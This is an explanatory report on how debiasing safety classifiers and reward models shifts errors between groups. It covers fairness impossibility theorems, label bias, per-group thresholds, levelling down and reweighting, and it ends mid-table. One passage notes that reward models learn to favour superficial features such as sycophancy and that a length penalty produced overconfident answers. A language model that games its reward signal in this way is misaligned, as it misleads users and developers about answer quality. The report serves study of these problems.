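# When Debiasing a Safety Classifier or Reward Model Moves the Errors to Other Groups

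## Safety classifiers, reward models and the errors they make on groups

A safety classifier is a program that estimates how likely a piece of text is to break a rule, such as one against hate speech or threats. Websites use these classifiers to moderate comments, and chatbot companies run them on users' messages and the chatbot's answers. A reward model is used earlier, during training. It scores answers to prompts, and developers use the scores to train a language model to answer better. Both tools make more mistakes on text by or about some groups of people than others. Debiasing is any change to data, training, scores or cut-offs meant to shrink a difference in errors between groups or to stop a model from relying on an irrelevant feature of the text.

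A debiasing step can reduce errors on one group and increase them on another. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a small language model to detect toxic comments, using 200,000 comments from the public Civil Comments collection. At a cut-off of 0.5, the model's error rate was 16.5 percentage points higher on comments mentioning gay or lesbian people, and 16.7 points higher on comments mentioning Black people, than on comments mentioning no identity. Surana then retrained the model with reweighting, a standard correction that makes comments from rare groups count more during training. The gap fell to 12.6 points for comments mentioning gay or lesbian people but rose to 22.8 points for those mentioning Black people.

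The test set had only 129 comments mentioning gay or lesbian people and 146 mentioning Black people. If the error rate on the remaining comments did not change, the improvement for the first group amounts to about five comments and the deterioration for the second to about nine. These samples are too small for the exact figures to be reliable, but anyone who had checked only the comments mentioning gay or lesbian people would have judged the correction a success.

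### From text to score to decision

A classifier learns from texts that people have labelled. In this report, a text is violating if it is labelled as breaking the rule, and benign if it isn't. The classifier gives each new text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the site flags every text that scores above a threshold. With a higher threshold, the site flags fewer benign texts but misses more violating ones. Changing the threshold doesn't require retraining the classifier.

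A biased toxicity score affects people differently depending on how a website uses it. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), an early attempt at debiasing a toxicity classifier, gives the example of a model that scores every comment containing the word "gay" too high. If a website deletes high-scoring comments, the error disadvantages people who write about gay topics. If moderators use the score to decide which comments to review first before publication, those comments may appear sooner and everyone else's later.

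We can count errors in an invented example, where a classifier outputs only two scores, 0.8 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Violating texts, flagged (score 0.8) | 240 | 80 |
| Benign texts, flagged (score 0.8) | 60 | 20 |
| Violating texts, missed (score 0.1) | 60 | 80 |
| Benign texts, passed (score 0.1) | 540 | 720 |
| Base rate | 300/900 = 33% | 160/900 = 18% |
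| False positive rate | 60/600 = 10% | 20/740 = 3% |
| False negative rate | 60/300 = 20% | 80/160 = 50% |

The base rate is the share of a group's texts that are violating. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign texts that the classifier wrongly flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of violating texts that it misses.

A classifier is calibrated for a group if a text's score matches the probability that it is violating. Among texts with a score of 0.8, 240 of 300 in Group A and 80 of 100 in Group B are violating, which is 80% in both groups. A score of 0.1 corresponds to a 10% chance in both, so the classifier is calibrated for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), a study of scores that predict whether defendants will reoffend, uses a slightly weaker definition, which requires only that a given score correspond to the same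 probability in each group, even if that probability differs from the score. Despite the calibration, benign texts from Group A are more than three times as likely to be flagged as those from Group B, because the groups have different base rates.

A model can also be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for one group. Before any correction, the average gap between the scores from Surana's model and the observed rates was 0.013 across the whole test set, but 0.144 on comments mentioning Jewish people. Part of that difference is probably noise, because Surana sorted the comments into 15 score bands and only 83 mentioned Jewish people. With so few comments per band, even a perfectly calibrated model would look somewhat miscalibrated.

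All of these quantities treat the labels as correct, but the labels can be biased. Iftimie and Zinn (2020), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, cite earlier findings that non-expert annotators label text as abusive more readily than experts do, especially text in African American English. Such labels inflate the measured base rate of abuse for the dialect, and when a classifier reproduces the annotators' mistakes, those predictions count as correct.

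### From pairs of answers to a reward

There is no answer key that says how many points a reply to "help me word this apology" deserves. What developers can collect is comparisons: they show a person, or another AI model, two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual way of turning comparisons into scores. It rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. If the reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the predicted probability that a judge prefers A is

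$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Scores of 2.0 for A and 0.5 for B differ by 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that 82% of judges would pick A. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each pair the penalty is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. In this example it is about 0.2 if the judge picked A and about 1.7 if the judge picked B, so the penalty is largest when the model is confident and wrong.

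A reward model's prediction depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to both doesn't change it. A reward of 7.3 therefore means nothing on its own, and there is no natural threshold below which an answer is "bad". The model makes an error when it gives the higher score to the answer that people liked less. Accuracy is the share of pairs it orders correctly, and FPR and FNR have no exact counterpart.

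Developers can use a trained reward model to train a language model, which in this role is called the policy. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the reference policy, which is the language model before this training. Best-of-N sampling avoids the computation this training requires by leaving the language model unchanged. The model generates several answers, and the user sees only the one with the highest score.

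Developers can also use the scores to filter training data. They generate a batch of answers (10 to 30 or more per prompt in successful cases, according to Lambert), keep the top scorers and train the language model further on those. In Lambert's example, which has five prompts and four answers to each, keeping the best answer per prompt selects one answer to every prompt, while keeping the five best answers overall selects two answers to one prompt and none to another. If a reward model gives lower scores whenever the question is in a certain dialect, the per-prompt rule cancels this out, since all the answers to a question are affected equally. The overall rule would reduce the dialect's share of the training data. Bradley-Terry training doesn't prevent such differences in scores between prompts, because it only compares answers to the same prompt.

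### Four ways to belong to the affected group

"Errors on a group" is ambiguous because the group's members could be a text's writers, the people it mentions, its targets, or the users whose questions it answers.

Much of the research on toxicity groups comments by the identity they mention. Dixon and colleagues do so because information about who wrote a comment is commonly unavailable. This gives odd results in some cases. Surana assigns each comment to a single identity, and the benign test comment "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks" is in the group for white people. The reweighted model gave it a toxicity score of 0.99, up from 0.68. This counts as an error on white people, although other people also have a stake in being able to say it.

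A classifier may flag a neutral sentence because it contains the word "woman", yet miss an actual attack on women. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a study of commercial moderation services, attributes the first error to people having aimed so much abuse at certain groups that the groups' names become a sign of abuse. This false positive silences a writer, who may well belong to the group and may even be reporting abuse, while the false negative leaves the target of an attack exposed. A single figure for "bias against women" would not distinguish between these errors.

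Other studies group text by dialect. Iftimie and Zinn used a program that guesses dialect to sort tweets into African American English and what they call white-aligned English. Dialect is a better indication of who is writing than a mention of a group, but the program is still guessing from words, and many Black authors write in mainstream English. Here, "group-marked text" means text that mentions a group or uses its dialect.

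A reward model's errors can affect the person asking the question. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on prompts and answers that software had translated into African American Language (their preferred term for the dialect). Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average. The models also gave higher scores to answers in mainstream English, even when the question was in the dialect. It isn't clear whether those higher scores are a harm, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. The drop in accuracy is more clearly a failure, because it means the model wrongly ranks the answers to someone's question, and that person may never see the scores.

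### Where an error can go

An error shift happens when a debiasing step lowers the error it targets but raises another. That other error can appear in four places.

Debiasing may replace one kind of error with the opposite kind for the same group. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) studied a technique in which people make minimal edits to training texts so that the label flips, for example turning a sexist tweet into a harmless one. This is meant to teach the classifier what makes a text sexist, rather than other features that sexist tweets in the training set happen to share. When a sexism classifier was trained with these edits, its false negative rate on posts containing gendered words fell from 64% to 33%, but its false positive rate rose from 16% to 37%. The test had 1,178 sexist and 1,046 harmless posts, so the classifier caught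 about 365 more sexist posts and flagged about 220 more harmless ones. The edits may not explain the whole change, because the share of sexist posts in the training data also rose, from about 44% to 50%, which would push a classifier toward flagging more posts.

The error may also land on another group that the researchers measured, as it did with Surana's Black and gay or lesbian comments. Iftimie and Zinn found a milder case. They trained a hate speech classifier so that its internal representation of a tweet would carry less information about dialect. The rate at which it wrongly labelled tweets "abusive" fell from 10.7% to 8.6% for African American English and rose from 4.9% to 5.9% for white-aligned English. The gap between the dialects shrank by 3.1 points, and about a third of that came from doing worse on white-aligned tweets. Somebody who looked only at the gap would have counted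 all of it as progress. (The method did next to nothing when the two dialects had different mixes of labels in the training data, so the result is a fragile one.)

Surana left out identities with fewer than 50 test comments, including Hindus and atheists, because the estimates would have been too unstable. The exclusion was statistically sound, but it means that nobody knows how the reweighting affected these groups. *Lost in Moderation* notes that earlier work on bias in moderation also left gaps. It concentrated on women and people of colour, mostly passed over LGBTQIA+ people, disabled people and Latinx people, and dealt mainly with English.

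Finally, the error may move to another feature of the text, with no group of people directly involved. This matters most for reward models, which learn to favour superficial features. *BiasReducer* (2026) lists seven that a correction might target: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. These features are interrelated, and correcting for one can increase the weight on another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalised long answers, and the resulting policy wrote shorter but overconfident ones.

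*Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble* (Sturman, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence that fixing one error doesn't always cause another. The researchers put a small model on top of three existing safety classifiers. They trained it on texts rewritten to cover many identity groups equally, and gave extra weight to the groups where a first attempt had done worst, setting the weights separately for safe and unsafe texts. For hate speech, the variation in scores between versions of a sentence that differ only in the group they name fell by 66%, while a standard measure of accuracy on the original test set fell by only 1.8%. The hate score for a question about what to tell someone who is coming out as gay fell from 0.50 to 0.02, and the score for a request for a letter threatening Latinos rose from 0.11 to 0.94. These two examples are hand-picked, and similar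 scores across groups don't guarantee few errors on each group.

When debiasing lowers the error rate on one group, the errors may be gone or they may have moved to other groups. What would someone have to measure to tell which happened? And do findings about toxicity classifiers also apply to reward models, whose scores are used to train another model?

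## Why different definitions of equal treatment conflict

Some error shifts follow from arithmetic alone. If one group's texts violate policy more often than another's, an imperfect classifier can't treat the two groups equally by every common definition, and a developer who equalises one measure will usually make another less equal.

Researchers identified this conflict during a dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Both claims were true. Similarly, a moderation classifier can wrongly flag one group's non-violating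 posts more often than another's, even when its flags are about equally likely to be right for both groups.

### Equally reliable flags and equal error rates

Northpointe's measure is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are correct. Chouldechova derived an equation that links PPV to the base rate and both error rates. The proof only requires counting, starting with N texts from a group with base rate p.

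1. There are pN violating texts. The classifier misses a share FNR of them, so it rightly flags pN × (1 − FNR).
2. For every right flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. (At a PPV of 80%, that is one wrong flag for every four right ones.) Multiplying this by the number of right flags gives the number of wrong flags.
3. The FPR is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of benign texts, (1 − p)N. The N cancels.

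$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times(1-\text{FNR})$$

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the only term on the right-hand side that can differ is p/(1 − p), the odds that a text is violating. Their FPRs must then differ in proportion to those odds. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) points out that the only exceptions are the extreme cases where the classifier makes no wrong flags or no correct ones.

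Here is an example with 1,000 texts from each group and base rates of 30% and 10%.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Violating texts | 300 | 100 |
| Rightly flagged | 240 | 80 |
| Missed | 60 | 20 |
| Benign texts | 700 | 900 |
| Wrongly flagged | 60 | 20 |
| PPV | 80% | 80% |
| FNR | 20% | 20% |
| FPR | 8.6% | 2.2% |

Suppose a developer wants to lower the first group's FPR to 2.2% while keeping its PPV at 80%. An FPR of 2.2% allows about 16 wrong flags, and a PPV of 80% means four right flags for each wrong one, so the classifier can make only about 62 right flags. It then misses the other 238 violating texts, and the FNR rises from 20% to 79%. The change prevents 44 wrong flags but lets through 178 more violating texts. If the group consists of texts that mention some identity, many of those 178 may be attacks on the people the correction was supposed to help.

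Raising the second group's FPR to 8.6% at the same PPV is impossible. It would require 77 incorrect flags and therefore 309 correct ones, but the group has only 100 violating texts.

The developer could instead let the PPVs differ, for example by degrading the classifier on the second group until its error rates match the first group's. The second group would then have 80 right flags and 77 wrong ones, a PPV of 51%, but nobody in the first group would be better off. A less wasteful version uses a different threshold for each group so that their error rates meet somewhere between their original levels.

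The same choice arose with COMPAS. In the data Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Equalising the false positive rates at the same positive predictive value (PPV) would have raised the false negative rate for Black defendants to about 70%. Chouldechova thinks letting the PPVs differ may be the best option, at least in some cases.

### The same conflict in the scores

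The equation above depends on a threshold. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result about the scores themselves. It considers three conditions: the scores are calibrated in each group, benign texts get the same average score in both groups, and violating texts get the same average score in both groups. All three can hold at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the classifier predicts perfectly.

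Their argument is short. If a classifier is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of violating texts in it (ten texts with a score of 0.3 include three violating ones, and 10 × 0.3 = 3). Let x be the average score of benign texts and y the average score of violating texts. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to

$$x = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y).$$

This has the same form as Chouldechova's equation, with x in place of the FPR and 1 − y in place of the FNR. Two groups with different base rates can share the same x and y only if x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. With equal base rates the conflict disappears, but a classifier can still be unfair, because it can be calibrated for both groups and much less accurate on one of them.

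We can turn the example into scores by giving every flagged text 0.8 and every other text the share of violating texts among those that passed in its group, which is 0.086 in the first group and 0.022 in the second. These scores are calibrated. Violating texts have nearly equal average scores in the two groups, 0.66 and 0.64, but benign texts average 0.147 in the first and 0.040 in the second.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version: if the three conditions nearly hold, then the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. For calibrated scores, Matsui Smola and Smola give the exact relationship. With subscripts for the two groups, it is

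$$(p_1-p_2)\,\big(x_1+1-y_1\big) = p_2\,(y_1-y_2) + (1-p_2)\,(x_1-x_2).$$

The left side is the difference in base rates times the first group's total error. The right side is a weighted sum of the disparities for violating and benign texts. In the example, both sides equal 0.098, and the weights are 0.1 for violating texts and 0.9 for benign texts. As long as the left side stays the same, a developer can reduce one disparity only by increasing the other. Reducing the benign disparity by one point increases the violating disparity by nine.

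*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when a developer keeps calibration and equalises only one kind of error. For a calibrated classifier, one error rate in a group is a fixed multiple of the other, so the two rise and fall together. If the developer can't improve the classifier for the worse-off group, the only way to reach equality is to make it worse for the other group. The paper's method does this by withholding information. It replaces the scores of a random share of the better-off group's texts with that group's base rate. Pleiss and colleagues proved that no other calibrated method reaches equality with fewer errors, provided the original classifiers were the best available.

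In the example, equalising the average scores of violating texts means replacing the scores of 3.6% of the first group's texts with 0.3. This widens the gap between the two groups' average scores for benign texts from 10.7 to 11.3 points. Equalising the benign averages instead is impossible. Even if every text in the second group scored 0.10, its benign texts would average only 0.10, below the first group's 0.147. Pleiss and colleagues ran into the same obstacle with COMPAS. On an income dataset, they could equalise the FNRs of men and women, but the difference in FPRs grew.

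Some developers want the classifier to flag the same share of each group. When base rates differ, even a perfect classifier fails this test. Flagging 20% of both groups in the example means missing at least 100 violating texts in the first and wrongly flagging at least 100 benign texts in the second. Matsui Smola and Smola proved a related result about classifiers whose internal representation hides a text's group. When base rates differ, a representation that hides the group completely, both overall and among violating and benign texts separately, carries no information about which texts are violating. This may partly explain why Iftimie and Zinn's method of hiding dialect did so little when the dialects had different mixes of labels.

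### What a better classifier can do

Both impossibility theorems are about equality between groups, so a developer can still lower every group's errors. Suppose better training data raises the PPV to 95% and lowers the FNR to 5% in both groups of the example. In the first group, the classifier now catches 285 violating texts, misses 15 and wrongly flags 15 benign ones. In the second, it catches 95, misses 5 and wrongly flags 5. The FPRs are 2.1% and 0.6%. All the error rates have fallen, and the first group's FPR is now lower than the 2.2% that previously required missing 178 more texts.

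The ratio between the two FPRs is still 3.9 to 1, as the equation requires, but the difference has shrunk from 6.3 points to 1.6. Pleiss and colleagues similarly conclude that the most useful change to COMPAS would be to reduce the errors for Black defendants by collecting more data or finding more informative features.

The theorems also don't explain why Surana's correction helped with comments mentioning gay or lesbian people but hurt with comments mentioning Black people. Chouldechova's equation for a group contains only that group's numbers, so nothing in it makes one group's errors rise when another's fall. That shift has to come from training, where all groups share one model.

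The conflict can also be avoided if calibration applies to the scores and equal error rates apply only to the decisions. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) shows when this is possible. In each group, the PPV must be at least as high as the threshold, and the share of violating texts among those that pass must be below it. For example, the degraded classifier from earlier has an FPR of 8.6% and an FNR of 20% in both groups. In the second group, 51% of flagged texts and 2.4% of the others are violating, so they get scores of 0.51 and 0.024. The first group keeps its scores of 0.8 and 0.086. The scores are then calibrated in both groups, and a threshold of 0.5 gives equal error rates.

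If the site later moves the threshold to 0.6, however, it will flag nothing in the second group. Flags are also still much less reliable for one group than for the other. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge that their method leaves predictive values unequal, though it did remove the gap in COMPAS's error rates while keeping its scores calibrated. They also found that more informative data makes it easier to reconcile calibration with equal error rates.

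### Is nearly equal good enough?

Few developers need error rates to match exactly. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that a small tolerance removes much of the conflict. With a margin of five percentage points on the false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value, they found solutions that met all three criteria when groups' base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes up to 20.

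The base rates in the example differ by 20 points, and a five-point tolerance can only just be met. If the PPVs are 82% and 78% and the FNRs are 22% and 18%, the FPRs are 7.3% and 2.6%, so all three differences are under five points. But benign texts in the first group are still almost three times as likely to be flagged. Because a five-point difference is small for an error rate of 40% but very large for one of 2%, anyone who sets a tolerance for a classifier with a low FPR should also check the ratio between the groups' FPRs.

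The reply also depends on the quality of the classifier. If both groups have a PPV of 50% and an FNR of 20%, their FPRs are 34% and 9%. Letting PPV and FNR each differ by five points between the groups (52.5% against 47.5%, and 22.5% against 17.5%) narrows the FPRs only to 30% and 10%.

Bell and colleagues tested their argument on five real datasets, including exam results, loans and diabetes risk. For each combination of an outcome and a trait such as sex or race, a program searched for a list of people to select that nearly equalised all three measures, with 30% of those on the list wrongly selected. It succeeded for at least one length of list in 29 of 32 cases. One of the three failures closely resembles the example. It compared rural and urban pupils in Ukraine, whose base rates on a German exam outcome were 27% and 9%. The program succeeded in another case where the difference was slightly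 larger but the base rates were higher, between 49% and 69%. Low base rates make near-equality harder, which is a problem for moderation systems that deal with rare violations.

A bigger problem with using these experiments as evidence about classifiers is that the program had access to the correct answers when it chose its lists. A list that satisfies the constraints shows that some set of decisions would be fair in this sense, but a classifier has to find those decisions from the text alone. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a model that can do this.

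They get an even more optimistic result when accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, takes the place of PPV. If γ is the margin and d is the difference in base rates, the share of all combinations of FPR and FNR that can satisfy the margins is

$$\frac{4\gamma}{d}-\frac{4\gamma^2}{d^2}.$$

For a margin of 5 points and a difference of 20, this is 75%. But that includes combinations nobody would want, such as an FPR and an FNR of 90% each. Accuracy can also hide the disparity that matters. The degraded classifier from earlier is 88% accurate in the first group and 90% accurate in the second, but its PPVs are 80% and 51%.

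Adding more measures to the list doesn't fully solve this. Matsui Smola and Smola proved that whenever two groups' data differ, a classifier that passes a finite list of fairness criteria will still violate some other criterion. This is a reason not to treat a passed checklist as proof of fairness. The result isn't evidence of harm, though, because the violated criterion may be trivial. For example, comments about Muslims and comments about women contain different words, and a criterion that detects this difference would count as violated.

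### Base rates that come from biased labels

These base rates all depend on labels, which can be biased. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues holds regardless of how the labels were produced, but equal error rates measured against biased labels may not be worth having. Chouldechova raises this problem for COMPAS, where the data record whether the police caught someone. The police solve fewer than half of violent crimes and about a fifth of property crimes. If they catch offenders from one group more often, the recorded base rates will differ even if the true ones don't.

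For toxicity, there is direct evidence that annotators contribute to the problem. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of moderation research, describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which models trained on widely used datasets labelled tweets in African American English offensive up to twice as often as others. Annotators became less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in. The wording was the same, so the extra offensive labels came from the annotators.

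Labels also vary with the annotators' beliefs. According to the same review, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Their labels are therefore more likely both to flag harmless posts by Black people and to miss posts that attack them. The effect of any one annotator's beliefs seems small, however. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports a correlation of only 0.09 between the racist-beliefs score and rating posts in African American English as racist.

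Biased labels can hurt fairness more than a shortage of data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments in which changing some of a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative hurt fairness considerably more than having too few examples from the group. With a fifth of the positive labels changed, the group got better results when it was left out of training altogether than when it was included. The size of the effect may not carry over to the dialect case, where the labeling errors go the other way, from benign to violating. Corrections can then harm other groups too. *GFLC* (2025), which proposes a method for repairing labels, cites earlier experiments in which forcing parity on faulty labels reduced accuracy for groups whose labels had been fine.

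Base rates can also change because people react to the classifier. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that equal error rates and equal predictive values can both hold if people adjust their behaviour to the rule. In content moderation, this adjustment could be harmful. If people whose harmless posts keep getting flagged stop posting, their group has fewer benign posts and its base rate goes up.

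Label bias can make a good correction look like a bad one. In the earlier example, the two groups might actually break the rule equally often, in 100 of 1,000 texts each, while annotators wrongly label 200 of the first group's benign texts as violating. (This is more extreme than Sap and colleagues found, but it keeps the example's numbers the same.) A classifier that has learned the annotators' mistakes flags 80 of the first group's 100 truly violating texts, 160 of the 200 mislabelled ones and 60 other benign texts. Its true FPR for that group is 220 out of 900, or 24%, but measured against the labels, it is 60 out of 700, or 8.6%.

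The developer then fixes the labels and retrains. The new classifier flags 80 of the truly violating texts and only 20 of the benign ones, so its true FPR falls to 2.2%, a large improvement, while its true FNR stays at 20%. But an auditor who still uses the old labels will count most of the 200 mislabelled texts as misses. If the 20 wrong flags are spread evenly over the benign texts, the auditor will measure an FPR of 2.2% and an FNR of 72%.

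Those figures are close to the 2.2% and 79% from the start of this section, where the developer lowered the FPR by letting through 178 more violating texts. To find out which of the two has happened, the auditor would need people who know the dialect to relabel the texts.

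## What fairness training does to a toxicity classifier's errors

Because all groups share one model, a correction aimed at one group can change the errors on another. A developer can change the training data, how much each mistake counts during training, or the classification threshold after training. In experiments with toxicity classifiers, all three have shifted errors between groups, although some corrections had only small side effects.

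### Adding missing examples

Rebalancing means adding the kinds of examples that a training set lacks. In the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues used, the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. The training data contained few harmless uses of the word, and the classifier gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man".

Dixon and colleagues calculated how many benign examples each of the most imbalanced identity terms needed to bring its toxic share down to the dataset average. They did this separately for comments of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and the classifier was sensitive to length. They then added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to the 127,820 training comments. Nobody had labelled these passages, but 99.5% of the 1,000 that were checked were benign.

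To test the result, they put identity terms into templates such as "I hate all ..." and "... people are just like everyone else", which gave 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They compared each term's FPR with the overall rate and added up the differences. This total fell by 29%, and the same total for FNRs fell by 16%. Adding 4,620 random Wikipedia passages instead brought no improvement, so the choice of examples mattered, not just their number.

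The corrected model also did about as well as the original on ordinary comments, with an AUC of 0.959 compared with 0.960. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

The classifier didn't miss more attacks on these templates, even though all the new examples were benign. But "I hate all ..." is an easy attack to catch, so the test doesn't show whether the classifier now misses subtler ones.

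### Giving each group its own threshold

A developer who can't retrain a model can still use a different threshold for each group, an approach that Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in 2016. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, tested it outside moderation, on programmes that can help only a limited number of people. Their aim was equal recall, which is the share of people in need that a programme reaches (1 minus the FNR). The procedure has three steps:

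1. Rank the people in each group by score.
2. For each person, calculate what recall the group would have if the programme selected everyone down to that person.
3. Merge the groups into one list, ordered by this recall, and select from the top until all the places are full.

One of the programmes, in Johnson County, Kansas, could offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of going back to jail. Recall was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people with a single threshold, but about equal with separate thresholds. The share of selected people who went back to jail barely changed. Rodolfa and colleagues got similar results for housing inspections, school dropouts and classroom fundraising, where the equivalent share changed by no more than one percentage point.

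The errors still moved, because the list has 500 places and each additional Black person on it replaces someone else, who may also have needed the help. Rodolfa and colleagues describe this as trading correct selections in one group for correct selections in another. The number of mistakes stays about the same, but they are spread more evenly across groups.

This may be harder in moderation. Rodolfa and colleagues suspect that their corrections reduced accuracy so little because the lists were short. The cut-off was high in the ranking, with many true cases just above and below it, so a small shift was enough to equalise recall. A site that wants to catch most toxic comments has to set its threshold much lower, where true cases are sparser. Equalising recall there takes larger shifts and causes more false flags.

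Surana tried setting a separate threshold for each group on the toxicity model from the start of this report. Surana used a separate set of comments to choose the thresholds that brought each group's error rate closest to that of comments mentioning no identity. On the test set, the gap fell from 19.9 to 19.7 points for comments mentioning white people and grew from 9.3 to 11.2 points for comments mentioning Muslims. Surana attributes this to a few benign comments that score so high that no threshold can separate them from the toxic ones.

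### Levelling down

In Johnson County, one group's loss allowed another group's gain. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) criticise corrections that close a gap by making results worse for the better-served group without helping anyone. They call this levelling down.

One example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developer can reclassify some Black patients from low to high risk when the system is unsure about them. This catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. At some point, reclassifying more Black patients would cause too many false alarms, but a gap in recall remains. The developer can still close the gap by reclassifying white patients from high to low risk, which leaves more white patients with undetected cancer without helping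 any Black patient.

Developers can cause this without intending to, because a measure of equality doesn't distinguish between equal recall at 90% and equal recall at 50%. They usually choose the most accurate model that passes the fairness test. Changing the decisions that the model is least sure about reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such decisions, so the most accurate solution is to raise recall in one group and lower it in the other until the two are equal. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on data about incomes and loans, and found this pattern in both. They also point out that fairness reports often give only the difference between groups, which hides the losses.

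Some corrections make every group worse off. *Debiasing by obfuscating with 007-classifiers promotes fairness in multi-community settings* (Shrestha and Srinivasan, 2025) compared several methods on tweets that a program had sorted by dialect into African American, Hispanic, Asian and white. One method, preferential sampling, copies some training texts and deletes others to even out the share of toxic texts across groups. On one dataset, it reduced the gap in false positive rates from 11.2 percentage points to 4.5, but the rate on white-dialect tweets rose from 9.5% to 31%, and the average for the other three dialects rose from 21% to 35%.

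Another method, tested on a different dataset, cut false flags by more than 90% for all groups, which reduced the gap by 95%. But F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, fell by 38% for the African American and Hispanic dialects, so the classifier was probably flagging very little.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum standard for every group instead of requiring equality. For a moderation classifier, this could be a maximum false positive rate and a maximum false negative rate. A developer could then meet the standard only by reducing the error rates of groups that exceed these limits.

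### Reweighting and group DRO

For the reweighting, which makes rare comments count more, Surana grouped comments by the identity they mention and by their label, so benign comments mentioning Muslims are one group and toxic comments mentioning Muslims are another. If there are N comments and G groups, each comment in a group of size n gets the weight

$$w = \frac{N}{G \times n}.$$

For example, with 160,000 comments and 20 groups, each comment in a group of 1,000 has a weight of 8, and each comment in a group of 100,000 has a weight of 0.08. Surana capped the weights at 50 so that a few comments from very small groups wouldn't dominate the training.

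Every group now has the same total weight, except those that reach the cap. Toxic comments mentioning white people count as much in total as benign ones, and the same is true of comments mentioning no identity. The weighting therefore removes the original data's association between mentions of white people and toxicity. Surana's figures imply that about a third of the test comments mentioning white people were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments.

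Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) changes each group's weight during training. After each batch of comments, the program calculates each group's average loss L, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are, and multiplies that group's weight by $e^{\eta L}$. Groups with larger losses gain weight, so the model's next updates concentrate on them. The constant η controls how quickly the weights change. Group DRO tries to minimise the loss of the group with the highest loss, rather than the average loss over all comments, as ordinary training does.

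Surana trained three versions of the language model DistilBERT, one with ordinary training, one with reweighting and one with group DRO. Each version trained on 160,000 comments, and the test set had 20,000. Surana compared the rankings using two variants of the AUC.

- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic comments from outside a group with benign comments that mention the group. If it is low, benign comments mentioning the group often score higher than actual toxic comments, which leads to false flags.
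- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) compares benign comments from outside the group with toxic comments that mention it. If it is low, toxic comments mentioning the group often score lower than harmless ones, which leads to misses.

| Comments mentioning | BPSN, ordinary | BPSN, reweighted | BPSN, group DRO | BNSP, ordinary | BNSP, reweighted | BNSP, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
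| White people | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| Christians | 0.912 | 0.972 | 0.938 | 0.951 | 0.831 | 0.903 |
| Women | 0.880 | 0.940 | 0.892 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.926 |
| Men | 0.865 | 0.925 | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.857 | 0.914 |
| Muslims | 0.823 | 0.910 | 0.894 | – | – | – |
| Gay or lesbian people | 0.801 | 0.917 | 0.896 | – | – | – |
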